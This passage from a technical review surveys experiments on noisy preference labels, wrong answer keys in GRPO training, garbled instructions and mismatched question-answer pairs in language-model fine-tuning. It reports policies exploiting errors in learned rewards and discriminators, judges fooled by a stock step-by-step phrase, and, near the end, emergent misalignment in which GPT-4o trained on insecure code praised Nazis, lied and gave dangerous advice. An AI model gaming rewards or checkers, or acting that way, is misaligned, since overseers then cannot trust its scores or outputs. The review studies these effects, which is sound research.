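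Tien and colleagues then added noise by simulating four imperfect raters. The first preferred the better recording with the Bradley-Terry probability, so most of its errors fell on close pairs, and it mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs overall. The second flipped 10% of labels at random, the third undervalued the early part of each recording, and the fourth skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high, and for two of the four raters it at least matched the accuracy with perfect labels, but the resulting policies did much worse.

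The researchers used EPIC distance to find out where the learned rewards went wrong. It measures how much two reward functions differ on a chosen set of states and actions, and is zero when they are equivalent. The table gives the distance from the true reward in the Feeding task for rewards learned from the rater whose errors fell mostly on close pairs.

| Labels | On the reward's training data | On the data the policy reached |
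|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Change due to noise | −0.029 | +0.034 |

Noise brought the learned reward closer to the true reward on the training data but moved it further away on the data the policy reached. Subtracting the change in distance on the training data from the change on the policy's data gives 0.063. A developer who checked only the training distribution would have preferred the noisy reward.

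The improvement on the training data may be specific to this kind of noise. Perfect labels show only which recording is better. If a rater errs more often on close pairs, the error rates also indicate how close the pairs are, which random flips would not do. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes this pattern of errors.

These distances come from one task, averaged over three runs, and they depend heavily on which states are used to compare the rewards. Elsewhere in the paper, a Feeding reward trained on perfect labels is again 0.165 from the true reward on its training data, so it is probably the same reward. On the states reached in that comparison, its distance is 0.309 instead of 0.130, a difference several times the effect of noise.

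The researchers also measured how far each policy moved from the recordings, using the KL divergence between their states and actions. Noise increased this divergence in three of four comparisons. In Feeding, it rose from 4.7 to 13.2 when the network's input included nuisance features such as joint angles, and from 7.0 to 8.0 when it did not. In Reacher, it rose with 7,140 pairs and fell slightly with 52,326. With noisy labels, adding pairs seemed to lower performance even though the share of wrong labels stayed the same. Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern in their linear model.

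Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for leaving the training data, using a second network to tell recorded states from new ones. Performance got worse because the policy exploited that network's errors too. The usual KL penalty for language models is harder to exploit in this way because the algorithm calculates it directly from token probabilities.

### Ensembles of language reward models

Researchers have studied noise and overoptimisation together in language models mainly to test remedies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained small reward models (44 million parameters) on data with 25% label noise and repeated the tests at 35%. An ensemble combines the scores of several separately trained reward models. These models tend to make different errors on unfamiliar answers, so when one overrates an answer, the others will often score it lower.

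The researchers optimised against the scores using best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model itself. At both noise levels, ensembles improved performance and reduced overoptimisation. With 25% noise and a small KL penalty, the researchers extended PPO to 10,000 steps, and performance with the ensembles stayed close to its best level throughout. They conclude that the ensembles removed the need to stop training early.

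That conclusion holds for random errors, which affect each trained model differently. Combining the models' scores won't remove a preference that most annotators share, such as one for long answers. A later section compares ensembles with other remedies, such as regularising a reward model's hidden states.

### GRPO and wrong answer keys

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is common in mathematics and programming, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. There is no learned score for the model to exploit, but the answer key can be wrong, and the program may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

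The most common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. GRPO also limits how much credit it gives for changing a token's probability, so that a single batch can't move the model very far.

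Suppose the question is 12 × 15, and the model answers 180 six times, 170 once and 190 once. If the answer key lists 180, the right answers each get an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones get −1.73. If the key wrongly lists 170, the one matching answer gets 2.65 and the other seven, including the six right ones, get −0.38. If the key wrongly lists 200, every answer gets zero reward and zero advantage, so the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong key therefore does the most direct harm when it matches a mistake the model already tends to make.

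*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that a model trained on entirely incorrect answers came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training raised accuracy by up to 24% over the untrained model. The paper suggested that training had brought out reasoning patterns the model learned in pretraining, in which case it would matter little whether the rewards were correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes these findings.

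Zhu and Kang first examined the supposedly wrong answers, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, had written and a program had marked as incorrect. Of the 20 they sampled, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

To remove such cases from the whole dataset, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and automatically compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists. They then used GPT-5 to judge the answers that did not match. They improved the judge's instructions until a manual check of 100 examples found no errors. They removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

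Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining data gave lower accuracy than training on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, and by 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Removing the correct answers may not explain the whole difference from the earlier result, because the two papers trained their models separately, though Zhu and Kang kept most of the original settings.

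The model trained with every answer wrong still improved over the untrained model. Zhu and Kang trained another model with a reward for putting its final answer in a box, whatever the answer was, and it did as well as the model trained on wrong answers or slightly better. So part of the effect Shao and colleagues observed was real, and training can improve this model's test scores without any information about which answers are right. Correct answers add about 9 points more.

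That extra accuracy seems to reflect better reasoning. The model trained on wrong answers beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem. When both had several attempts, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Its solutions were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 after clean training.

Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to the model being rewarded for repeating its own mistakes. The wrong answers used as labels came from the same model before training, like the key that gives 170 in the multiplication example. The model easily produced them again, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers. Using random integers between 1 and 1,000 as answers did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. This is surprising, because the model should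 rarely match a random key and so should learn nothing from most questions. GRPO's normalisation may be part of the reason. In their groups of 16, a single chance match gets an advantage of 3.9, and nearly every such match rewards a wrong answer.

### Human errors in database queries

To test human errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a query that should retrieve the answer. They randomly sampled 600 training items. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, and the two repeated this until they agreed. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

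Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, had 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy after training on the original items than after training on the corrected ones. The errors in the original items depend on the question, as human errors usually do. They often arise because a question is ambiguous or because the annotator misunderstood what a database column contained, and such a misunderstanding can recur in many queries.

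BIRD's annotators also wrote its test set, so the test items needed correction too. An independent group had corrected 161 of the 498 items that Zhu and Kang used. On the uncorrected version, a model that had learned the annotators' mistakes could have been marked correct for repeating them, and the measured harm from noise would have been too small.

A noise rate of 62% would ruin a preference dataset if the errors were random, because a preference pair has only one possible wrong label. The damage here was much smaller because queries can be wrong in many different ways, so the errors don't consistently favor one alternative. Some of the faulty queries may also have returned the right result for certain attempts, since the reward depended on comparing results.

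### Random errors and a threshold

Whether a noisy checker merely slows learning or reverses it depends on which answers it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call the chance of accepting a wrong answer the false-positive rate, FP, and the chance of rejecting a right one the false-negative rate, FN. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − FN and a wrong answer with probability FP. The difference is

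J = 1 − FN − FP

If both rates equal ε, J is the shrinkage factor 1 − 2ε from the theory section.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues show that the probability p of a wrong answer changes over training at the rate

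dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, apart from the minus sign. When J is above zero, wrong answers become less likely until they disappear. When J is below zero, they take over. At zero, training has no direction. The position of the threshold doesn't depend on the model or on the difficulty of the question, as long as the model sometimes produces right answers.

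The researchers tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They flipped the verdicts of the test programs at random, ran each setting five times, and stopped training after two passes through 10,239 training problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
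| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The change at J = 0 is as sharp as the theory predicts. The model still learned somewhat when the checker wrongly rejected 70% of correct solutions, but it lost nearly all of its ability when the checker accepted wrong solutions slightly more often than correct ones. At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula predicts this difference early in training. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a checker with only false negatives rejects almost everything, so σ is small and J/σ is 1.6. With only false positives, σ is larger and J/σ is 0.7.

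The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that noise with J above zero affects the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome. The experiment can't confirm this, because training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. The claim also requires training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, p settles where the reward's push towards right answers balances the penalty's pull back to the starting model. A smaller J weakens the push, so noise leaves the model permanently worse. Developers who train chatbots on preferences usually include such a penalty.

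### Correcting the rewards

If the two error rates are known, a developer can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose replacing each observed reward R by

(R − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1 after rounding. A wrong answer is accepted 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0 after rounding. The correction makes the rewards right on average but increases their variance, especially when high error rates make the denominator small.

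A second version needs only the false-negative rate (FN). It multiplies the training update by FN for an accepted answer and by FN − 1 for a rejected one (0.2 and −0.8 in the example). The average weight is then zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. The model improves because wrong answers become less likely, which leaves more probability for right ones.

Neither version works if a developer feeds the adjusted rewards directly into GRPO. The adjustment subtracts one constant from every reward in a group and divides by another, and GRPO's normalisation reverses this exactly. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass the normalisation.

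Cai and colleagues tested the second version on real checking errors. A rule-based program supplied the rewards, and a small language model re-examined a sample of the rejected answers to estimate how many were right. Correcting the rewards with this estimate raised four models' average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected program. Using the language model's verdicts as rewards gave worse results than the program for all four. Training can also exploit a weakness in language models used as judges. In work the paper cites, judges accepted 35 to 67% of wrong solutions that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

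The derivation assumes that all right answers are equally likely to be marked wrong, and that all wrong answers are equally likely to be marked right. Cai and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by setting the false negative rate to 5% for answers in standard formats and 45% for those in unusual ones, with 20% false positives throughout. Training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for both kinds of format and the threshold theory predicts an improvement. Training with one correction raised accuracy to 31.2%, and training with the other raised it to 31.9%.

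Zhu and Kang found no such benefit. When half the mathematics answers were wrong, the second correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, even though they gave it the true noise rate. Four other GRPO variants, designed to make training more stable or less biased, also failed to help, and all five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3% below training on clean data. On BIRD, models trained with the correction were still 5.1 to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on items whose errors had been fixed.

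A checker that makes mistakes about formats still accepts most right answers to every question, at least in the standard format, and accepts few wrong ones. J is therefore positive for each question, and right answers earn more reward than wrong ones on average. When a question's key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer to it, so FN is 1 and J is at most zero, however many attempts the model makes. If half the keys in a dataset are wrong, the average J can be about 0.5, even though J is 1 for some questions and zero or negative for others. A correction based on the average applies the same adjustment to both groups.

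Cai and colleagues identify the part of the error that their method can't remove, which is the covariance between the checker's mistakes and the features of the answers that training can change. If a stock opening phrase makes the checker accept wrong answers, training will make the phrase more common, and no fixed adjustment will prevent this.

The correction may also have failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments for a simpler reason. Their listed settings include GRPO's usual advantage normalisation for every mathematics run. If they also applied it to the corrected rewards, it would have cancelled out the correction, and the results should match GRPO's. A test on wrong answer keys without the normalisation could distinguish between the two explanations.

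### Accuracy outside mathematics

Few of these tests involve distribution shift to new subjects. Zhu and Kang trained and tested on mathematics problems. AIME 2025 and AMC 2024 came out after the last update to the model they trained, so it could not have memorised the solutions, but the subject was still mathematics. They also used BIRD for both training and testing, and Rad and colleagues used coding problems for both. The robot policies and the language models optimised against noisy reward models did move away from their training data, but training itself caused that shift.

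The exception is a small test by Cai and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with clean or noisy rewards and measured its accuracy on four benchmarks of other abilities. These were MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Benchmark | Before training | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Points lost to noise |
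|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.7% | 61.1% | 50.0% | 11.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 73.9% | 73.9% | 43.9% | 30.0 |
| HellaSwag | 55.0% | 55.9% | 33.9% | 22.0 |
| GPQA | 28.4% | 29.1% | 19.4% | 9.7 |

Training on clean rewards hardly affected these abilities, while training on noisy rewards damaged all of them. Both corrections brought accuracy back to within half a point of the results with clean rewards. The losses from noisy rewards are far larger than most of the losses that reward models showed on unfamiliar benchmarks after training on flipped preference labels.

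Fully calculating the extra loss under shift would require the matching loss in mathematics, which Cai and colleagues show only as a plot. Their other results suggest an upper limit for the loss in mathematics. The same model solved 12.6% of mathematics problems before training and 17.3% after their best run with real checkers. If clean rewards brought it to a similar level, noise could lower its mathematics score by no more than about 17 points. The losses on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are larger, so the extra loss there would be positive, but the model also had far more points to lose on those benchmarks.

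The model trained on noisy rewards scored 19.4% on GPQA, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it lost something other than knowledge. It may have stopped giving its answers in the form that the test required. If so, the same problem may explain part of the loss on the other benchmarks, and a small amount of further training might fix it. The table covers only one small model and gives no margin of error.

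None of these benchmarks measures alignment. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, so even the large losses in the table concern only what the model can do. A model can become better at mathematics while becoming more willing to help with a crime, and grading its mathematics answers does not show whether it flatters its users. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, had generally looked good in the company's standard evaluations.

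## Experiments with noisy instructions

The errors in the last two sections were all in the labels, such as a flipped preference or a wrong answer key. Instruction noise affects the question. In one form, the wording is garbled but the answer is correct. In the other, the question is clear but the answer doesn't match it, as when the bleach question is paired with advice on descaling a kettle. Researchers have tested the first form directly. For the second, they have mostly removed information from the instructions rather than making them wrong.

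### Garbled wording with a correct answer

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, garbled the instructions in three public datasets and left the answers unchanged. The datasets have 122,806 examples: 52,002 with answers by GPT-4, 55,793 language tasks such as classification and translation, and 15,011 that people wrote. They made five versions, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the instructions garbled, and divided the garbled instructions evenly among six methods. Two of the methods used the language model BERT to supply new words.

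| Method | Original instruction | Garbled instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words | Translate the sentence into French | Translate sentence French |
| Shuffle 25% of words | Summarize the following paragraph | following the Summarize paragraph |
| Delete 25% of words | Which sentence has the correct adjective order | Which has the correct adjective |
| Replace 25% of words | Which sentence has the correct adjective order | Which sentence has the following adjective order |
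| Insert 25% more words | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter form, easier than to understand form better |
| Misspell 25% of words | Which sentence has the correct adjective order | Which sntnc has the correct adjectivee order |

The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune pretrained Qwen-2.5 models (7 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion) on each version for one epoch. They tested the models on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They also garbled the test prompts, using the same six methods and five rates.

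The largest effect appeared in Qwen 7B on BBH. The table shows its accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning first and when it had to answer directly.

| Training instructions | Reasoning, clean prompts | Reasoning, garbled prompts | Direct, clean prompts | Direct, garbled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.7% | 54.9% | 31.0% | 14.5% |
| All clean | 66.8% | 50.6% | 50.5% | 43.2% |
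| Half garbled | 67.0% | 54.8% | 50.2% | 41.9% |
| All garbled | 66.6% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 42.1% |

When the model reasoned first, tuning on clean instructions lowered its accuracy on garbled prompts by 4.3 points and left its accuracy on clean prompts almost unchanged. Compared with tuning on clean instructions, tuning on the half-garbled mix raised accuracy by 0.2 points on clean prompts and 4.2 points on garbled ones, a difference of 4.0 points. The gain on garbled prompts only returned the model to about its accuracy before any tuning.

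The benefit also disappeared when the model answered directly. In that setting, clean tuning gave the best score on garbled prompts. If clean tuning had made Qwen 7B worse at reading garbled text, the harm should appear in both columns. Perhaps garbled prompts disrupted how the clean-tuned model set out its reasoning or its final answer.

None of the other three models shows as large an effect on garbled prompts. Each cell in the next table gives the points gained by training on all-garbled instead of all-clean instructions, first on clean test prompts and then on garbled ones.

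| Model | MMLU, no worked examples | MMLU, five worked examples | BBH, reasoning | BBH, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | +0.1 / +0.5 | 0.0 / +0.3 | −0.2 / +3.2 | −0.5 / −1.1 |
| Llama 8B | −0.4 / +0.2 | +0.2 / +0.5 | +3.2 / +0.3 | +2.2 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.0 / +0.4 | 0.0 / +0.1 | −0.2 / 0.0 | +0.5 / +0.4 |
| Llama 70B | +0.9 / +1.2 | +0.5 / +1.4 | −0.1 / +0.7 | +0.8 / +1.7 |

Of these 32 differences, 25 are smaller than one point. Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but these are 0.0 for every model on clean MMLU prompts, so the runs probably repeated only the test, not the training. We don't know how much the scores would change with retraining, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance.

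Llama 8B's two large gains on clean BBH prompts look doubtful for another reason. After clean tuning, this model scored 63.0% on clean prompts and 63.4% when a quarter of them were garbled. Its accuracy then fell by a little over two points with each further quarter garbled, which suggests that its true accuracy on clean prompts is nearer 66%. If so, the 3.2-point gain would be close to zero.

The GSM8K scores on garbled prompts are stranger still. Untuned Qwen 7B solved 79.9% of the clean problems. With a quarter of the prompts garbled it solved 12.5%, and the score then rose to 22.9%, 33.0% and 42.7% as the garbled share grew to 100%. A mixed test set should score somewhere between its clean and garbled parts, as the mixed sets for MMLU and BBH do. If a quarter of the prompts are garbled, that would be

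0.75 × 79.9% + 0.25 × 42.7% = 70.6%

The reported numbers are close to 42.7% multiplied by the garbled share, which gives 10.7%, 21.4% and 32.0%. It looks as if the evaluation marked nearly all the correct answers to unaltered problems in the mixed sets as wrong. This is a guess, because the paper describes the measure only as exact match, but it is enough reason to disregard every GSM8K score on garbled prompts.

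### Regularisation or familiarity

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that garbled instructions work as regularisation, by discouraging the model from depending on particular phrasings. They cite a proof from 1995 about adding small random noise to a model's inputs. If the noise has mean zero and variance s² in each direction, and the model f is trained with squared error, the average loss becomes approximately

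(f(x) − y)² + s² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

after dropping a term that averages out near the best fit. The second part penalises outputs that change sharply when the input changes a little. Deleting a quarter of an instruction is hardly a little, so the proof is at most an analogy here.

A simpler explanation is that training on garbled prompts gets the model used to them before the garbled test. General regularisation should also help on clean prompts, whereas familiarity should help only on garbled ones. If we leave out Llama 8B's BBH results, the average gain in the table is 0.1 points on clean prompts and 0.7 on garbled ones, which favours familiarity. Each model also saw its data only once, so there was little overfitting for regularisation to correct.

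Familiarity doesn't explain everything. It predicts that a model trained only on garbled instructions will do best on a fully garbled test, but Qwen 7B scored a point higher after training on the half-garbled mix when it reasoned before answering. Llama 70B improved on clean prompts in three of its four tests. Input noise can also help on clean prompts under other conditions. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the training text. This raised the score of a Llama 2 model trained on Alpaca from 29.8% to 64.7% on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to ordinary prompts. Part of that gain may come from style, because length and tone affect these comparisons as well as content.

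Alajrami and colleagues used the same six methods to add noise to the training and test instructions. A better test would use different kinds of noise for each, for example by training on misspellings and testing on speech-recognition errors. Their benchmarks covered different tasks from the training data, but they ran no matching test on held-out training tasks, so they did not measure how much more the noise lowers performance on a new subject than on a familiar one.

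To test how much damage an instruction can take, they trained Llama 8B on the GPT-4 data with 25 to 100% of the words in the instructions shuffled, then tested it on clean prompts. With all the words shuffled, BBH accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 60.9% after training on the original instructions, and GSM8K accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 56.0%. The standard deviations are between 1 and 2 points and the scores follow no steady trend between the extremes, so the results are fair evidence that shuffling does little harm, but not that it helps. This may be because a shuffled instruction still contains words like "summarize" and "paragraph", and the paragraph comes straight after it. *Understanding how Language Models Learn Under Constrained or Noisy Settings* (Alajrami, 2025) reports similar resilience in models that received only some of the characters in their input.

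### Toxicity and truthfulness after noisy training

Alajrami and colleagues also ran two tests closer to alignment. ToxiGen prompts a model to write hateful text about various groups, and a classifier counts how often the model does so. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and two judge models rate whether the answers are true and informative.

Both small models were less toxic after training on fully garbled instructions. Llama 70B was least toxic when 75% of the instructions were garbled, and Qwen 72B when none were. On TruthfulQA, three of the four models did better after training on fully garbled instructions, while Qwen 7B did best without any tuning.

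In side experiments, the researchers trained Llama 8B on one dataset at a time. With the human-written data, shuffling a quarter of the words in each instruction lowered the share of toxic outputs from 87.4% to 84.0% and raised the share of true and informative answers from 32.8% to 36.2%. These changes are small compared with the effect of switching datasets. After training on the GPT-4 data with clean instructions, the same model gave true and informative answers 60.2% of the time, but more of its outputs were toxic (91.1%).

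Alajrami and colleagues propose that noise pushes a model towards sounder reasoning. The lower toxicity could also have a simpler explanation, since a model that follows instructions slightly less well will also write slightly less hate speech on request. All these tests used clean prompts, so they don't show how a model responds to a misspelled or scrambled harmful request. Garbled wording matters most for safety in such requests, because a model may fail to recognise what it should refuse.

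### When the answer depends on the instruction

Garbling an instruction can change the task. One BBH question asks which sentence has the correct adjective order. When "following" replaced "correct", Llama 70B picked the option that the answer key marked wrong, but the altered question no longer had a right answer. In training data, the same method could change "translate into French" to "translate into German" while the paired response was still in French.

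How much harm a wrong instruction does depends on the rest of the dataset. If every task is translation into French, a model can ignore the instruction and still be right, so a wrong instruction changes nothing. But if half the tasks ask for German, the correct language depends on the instruction, and a French translation paired with a request for German is a wrong label. It makes no difference whether a script corrupted the instruction or an annotator wrote the wrong answer, because the model receives the same pair.

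*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses training examples that each contain two contradictory text-processing tasks, one in the system message (the developer's standing instructions) and one in the user's message. The system message's task takes priority, so the instructions determine which response is preferred. Short Python programs carry out both tasks, producing the preferred and rejected responses. The researchers made 9,544 pairs from 99 instructions, and each pair has a counterpart in which the two instructions swap roles. The labels are as reliable as the programs, but a script that confused the two roles would reverse all 9,544 of them, even though every response would still correctly carry out one of the instructions.

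Random mismatches are easier to analyse. Suppose a script moves a share m of the answers to unrelated questions. With unlimited data, a model trained on the result learns

(1 − m) · p(y | x) + m · p(y)

where p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x in the clean data, and p(y) is how common that answer is overall. As an invented example, suppose that one request in ten is dangerous and that the clean data refuse exactly those. With 30% of answers misplaced, the model would refuse 73% of dangerous requests and 3% of safe ones. The gap between the two is 1 − m, or 70 points, so 1 − m does the job that 1 − 2ε did for flipped preferences. Refusal remains the likelier response to a dangerous request until m passes 56%.

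The model's response to the other 27% of dangerous requests is harder to predict. The misplaced answers in the data were unrelated to those requests. A model that has learned to stay on topic might learn from those answers only that it needn't refuse, and then comply.

### Stripped definitions and wrong examples

The closest experiment to this is in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023), which trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on over 800 language tasks and tested it on tasks it had not seen. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, one or two worked examples and the item to solve.

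One experiment reduced the task definitions to a list of permitted labels for classification and removed them entirely for free-text tasks. Another replaced the worked example with one that had the right format but the wrong answer. In both, the model was still trained on the correct answer for the item itself.

Neither change hurt performance much. Models trained on stripped definitions scored almost as well on new tasks as those trained on full ones. Models trained with wrong examples did about as well as those trained with correct ones when they had no more than 50 training items per task, and slightly worse at 200. The stripped definitions left out information but added nothing false, although later work sometimes describes them as misleading. The wrong examples did contradict the correct answer, so that experiment tests mismatch, but only mildly, because the model also had the definition.

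The test may have been too easy to show the damage. After training on one item per task, the model gave a permitted label 97% of the time, up from 27%, and its classification accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. Guessing at random among the permitted labels scores 42.6%, so most of the early gain could have come from learning the answer format, which a model can do even with a useless definition in the prompt.

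Kung and Peng repeated the experiment on definitions with LLaMA-7B, which scored well above guessing. On new tasks, stripped definitions lowered its classification accuracy from 59.2% to 56.6%, and its score for overlap with reference texts on writing tasks from 48.8 to 45.8. Without the matching losses on new items from the training tasks, we can't tell whether stripping the definitions did more harm on unfamiliar tasks.

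Wrong examples did more harm at test time than in training. When Kung and Peng put them in the test prompts, scores fell for every model, including the one trained on wrong examples. Alpaca, which was already tuned on varied instructions, lost 9.6 points on writing tasks when they tested it with stripped definitions, so it had been using the information they removed.

### Training on answers alone

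Two later studies removed the instructions entirely. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,030 answers in a carefully chosen dataset, leaving each question blank. They then compared it on ordinary prompts with a version trained on both questions and answers, using a language model as the judge and correcting for length. The answers-only model won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the untuned model won 2.4%.

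Llama 2 may have already seen instruction data in pretraining, so the researchers repeated the test with OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any. The OLMo model trained only on answers had a 43.7% win rate. The result also held when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the answers.

Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to what a model learns in pretraining. They measured how often a model gave an instruction's own answer in the Alpaca dataset a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction. Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. The real figure may be higher, since long answers get lower probabilities than short ones regardless of how well they fit. Before tuning, the model usually ranks the matching answer above the other one, but it ranks other kinds of text, such as a list of further questions,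 above both. Training on answers makes answers in general more probable.

We can learn a good deal about missing and garbled instructions from the answers-only results, but very little about wrong ones. A model that can learn without questions may still be harmed by mismatched ones. The formula above has the same solution in both cases, because only p(y) is left when m is 1, but the two kinds of training affect the model differently. When the question is missing, nothing in training discourages the model from using one later. When every question comes with an unrelated answer, a model that relies on the question makes worse predictions, so training reduces that reliance. The correction for each token also grows with how improbable the model found it, so an answer that clearly doesn't belong changes the model more than one that does.

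In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) found that a model trained without instructions missed more of the details in a prompt. On a test that breaks each prompt into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after normal tuning and 69% after training on answers alone. One prompt asked for physics questions with keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons. The answers-only model followed the general request but put the keywords first and used commas. Small details like these are also the first to be lost when an instruction is garbled.

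An and colleagues also measured refusal, which makes theirs the most direct test of aligned behaviour in this group. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals, each naming the safety rule behind it, into 1,000 ordinary answers, again without any questions, so the models never saw which requests the refusals belonged to. The trained models refused dangerous requests from four other collections far more often than models trained without refusals. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on complete pairs, but this took more refusals in the training data. They were no more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

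A pretrained model can therefore match refusals to the right requests on its own, even when the requests come from new sources. However, the study had no misplaced refusals. If a faulty script had attached refusals to recipes and travel questions, training would have worked against this matching, so the good result depends on the absence of such contrary examples. An and colleagues also didn't test on held-out requests from the collection that supplied the refusals, so there is no in-domain figure for comparison.

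Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on a single narrow task and found that most still followed other instructions reasonably well, though those trained on chess games did not. A Llama 2 model trained only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, and it wrote verse mainly when the prompt resembled its training prompts. The effects of a mismatch in one kind of question might likewise stay limited to similar questions. However, all this training data was correct, and the next section describes narrow sets of bad answers whose effects do spread.

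### Tests in which a model has to read the instruction

MMLU and BBH are poor tests for mismatch damage. A multiple-choice question with four options makes the task obvious, so a model that had learned to ignore instructions could still score well. Two newer benchmarks avoid this problem by using instructions that go against a model's habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) has eight types of such instructions, including requests for code without comments, text with deliberate typing errors and intentionally incorrect answers, which are rare in ordinary fine-tuning data. A wrong answer that the instruction asked for is not a mismatch, and the next section covers training on such answers. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests whether small models can override a familiar task when told to, and notes that earlier work on instruction tuning mostly measured whether models could do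 new tasks.

Both benchmarks test models trained on ordinary data, so neither measures the effect of noise. They would suit an experiment that none of these studies ran, in which researchers swap a known share of the training instructions between examples and then test the model on requests where only the instruction determines the right answer. Adding dangerous requests from inside and outside the training domain would show whether the noise weakens refusal more outside it.

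## Wrong answers in demonstration data and behaviour on unrelated questions

In the experiments so far, wrong labels mostly made models less accurate. Wrong answers in supervised fine-tuning can also make a model malicious on questions unrelated to its training data. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original results.

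In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. They then asked the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks, the figure rose to 65%.

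They also trained one control model on secure code written for the same requests, and another on the same flawed code but with requests that explicitly asked for flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on ordinary questions. The second control shows that a bad answer's effect depends on the instruction that comes with it, which is the basis of a remedy described below.

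The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the same researchers had registered in advance.

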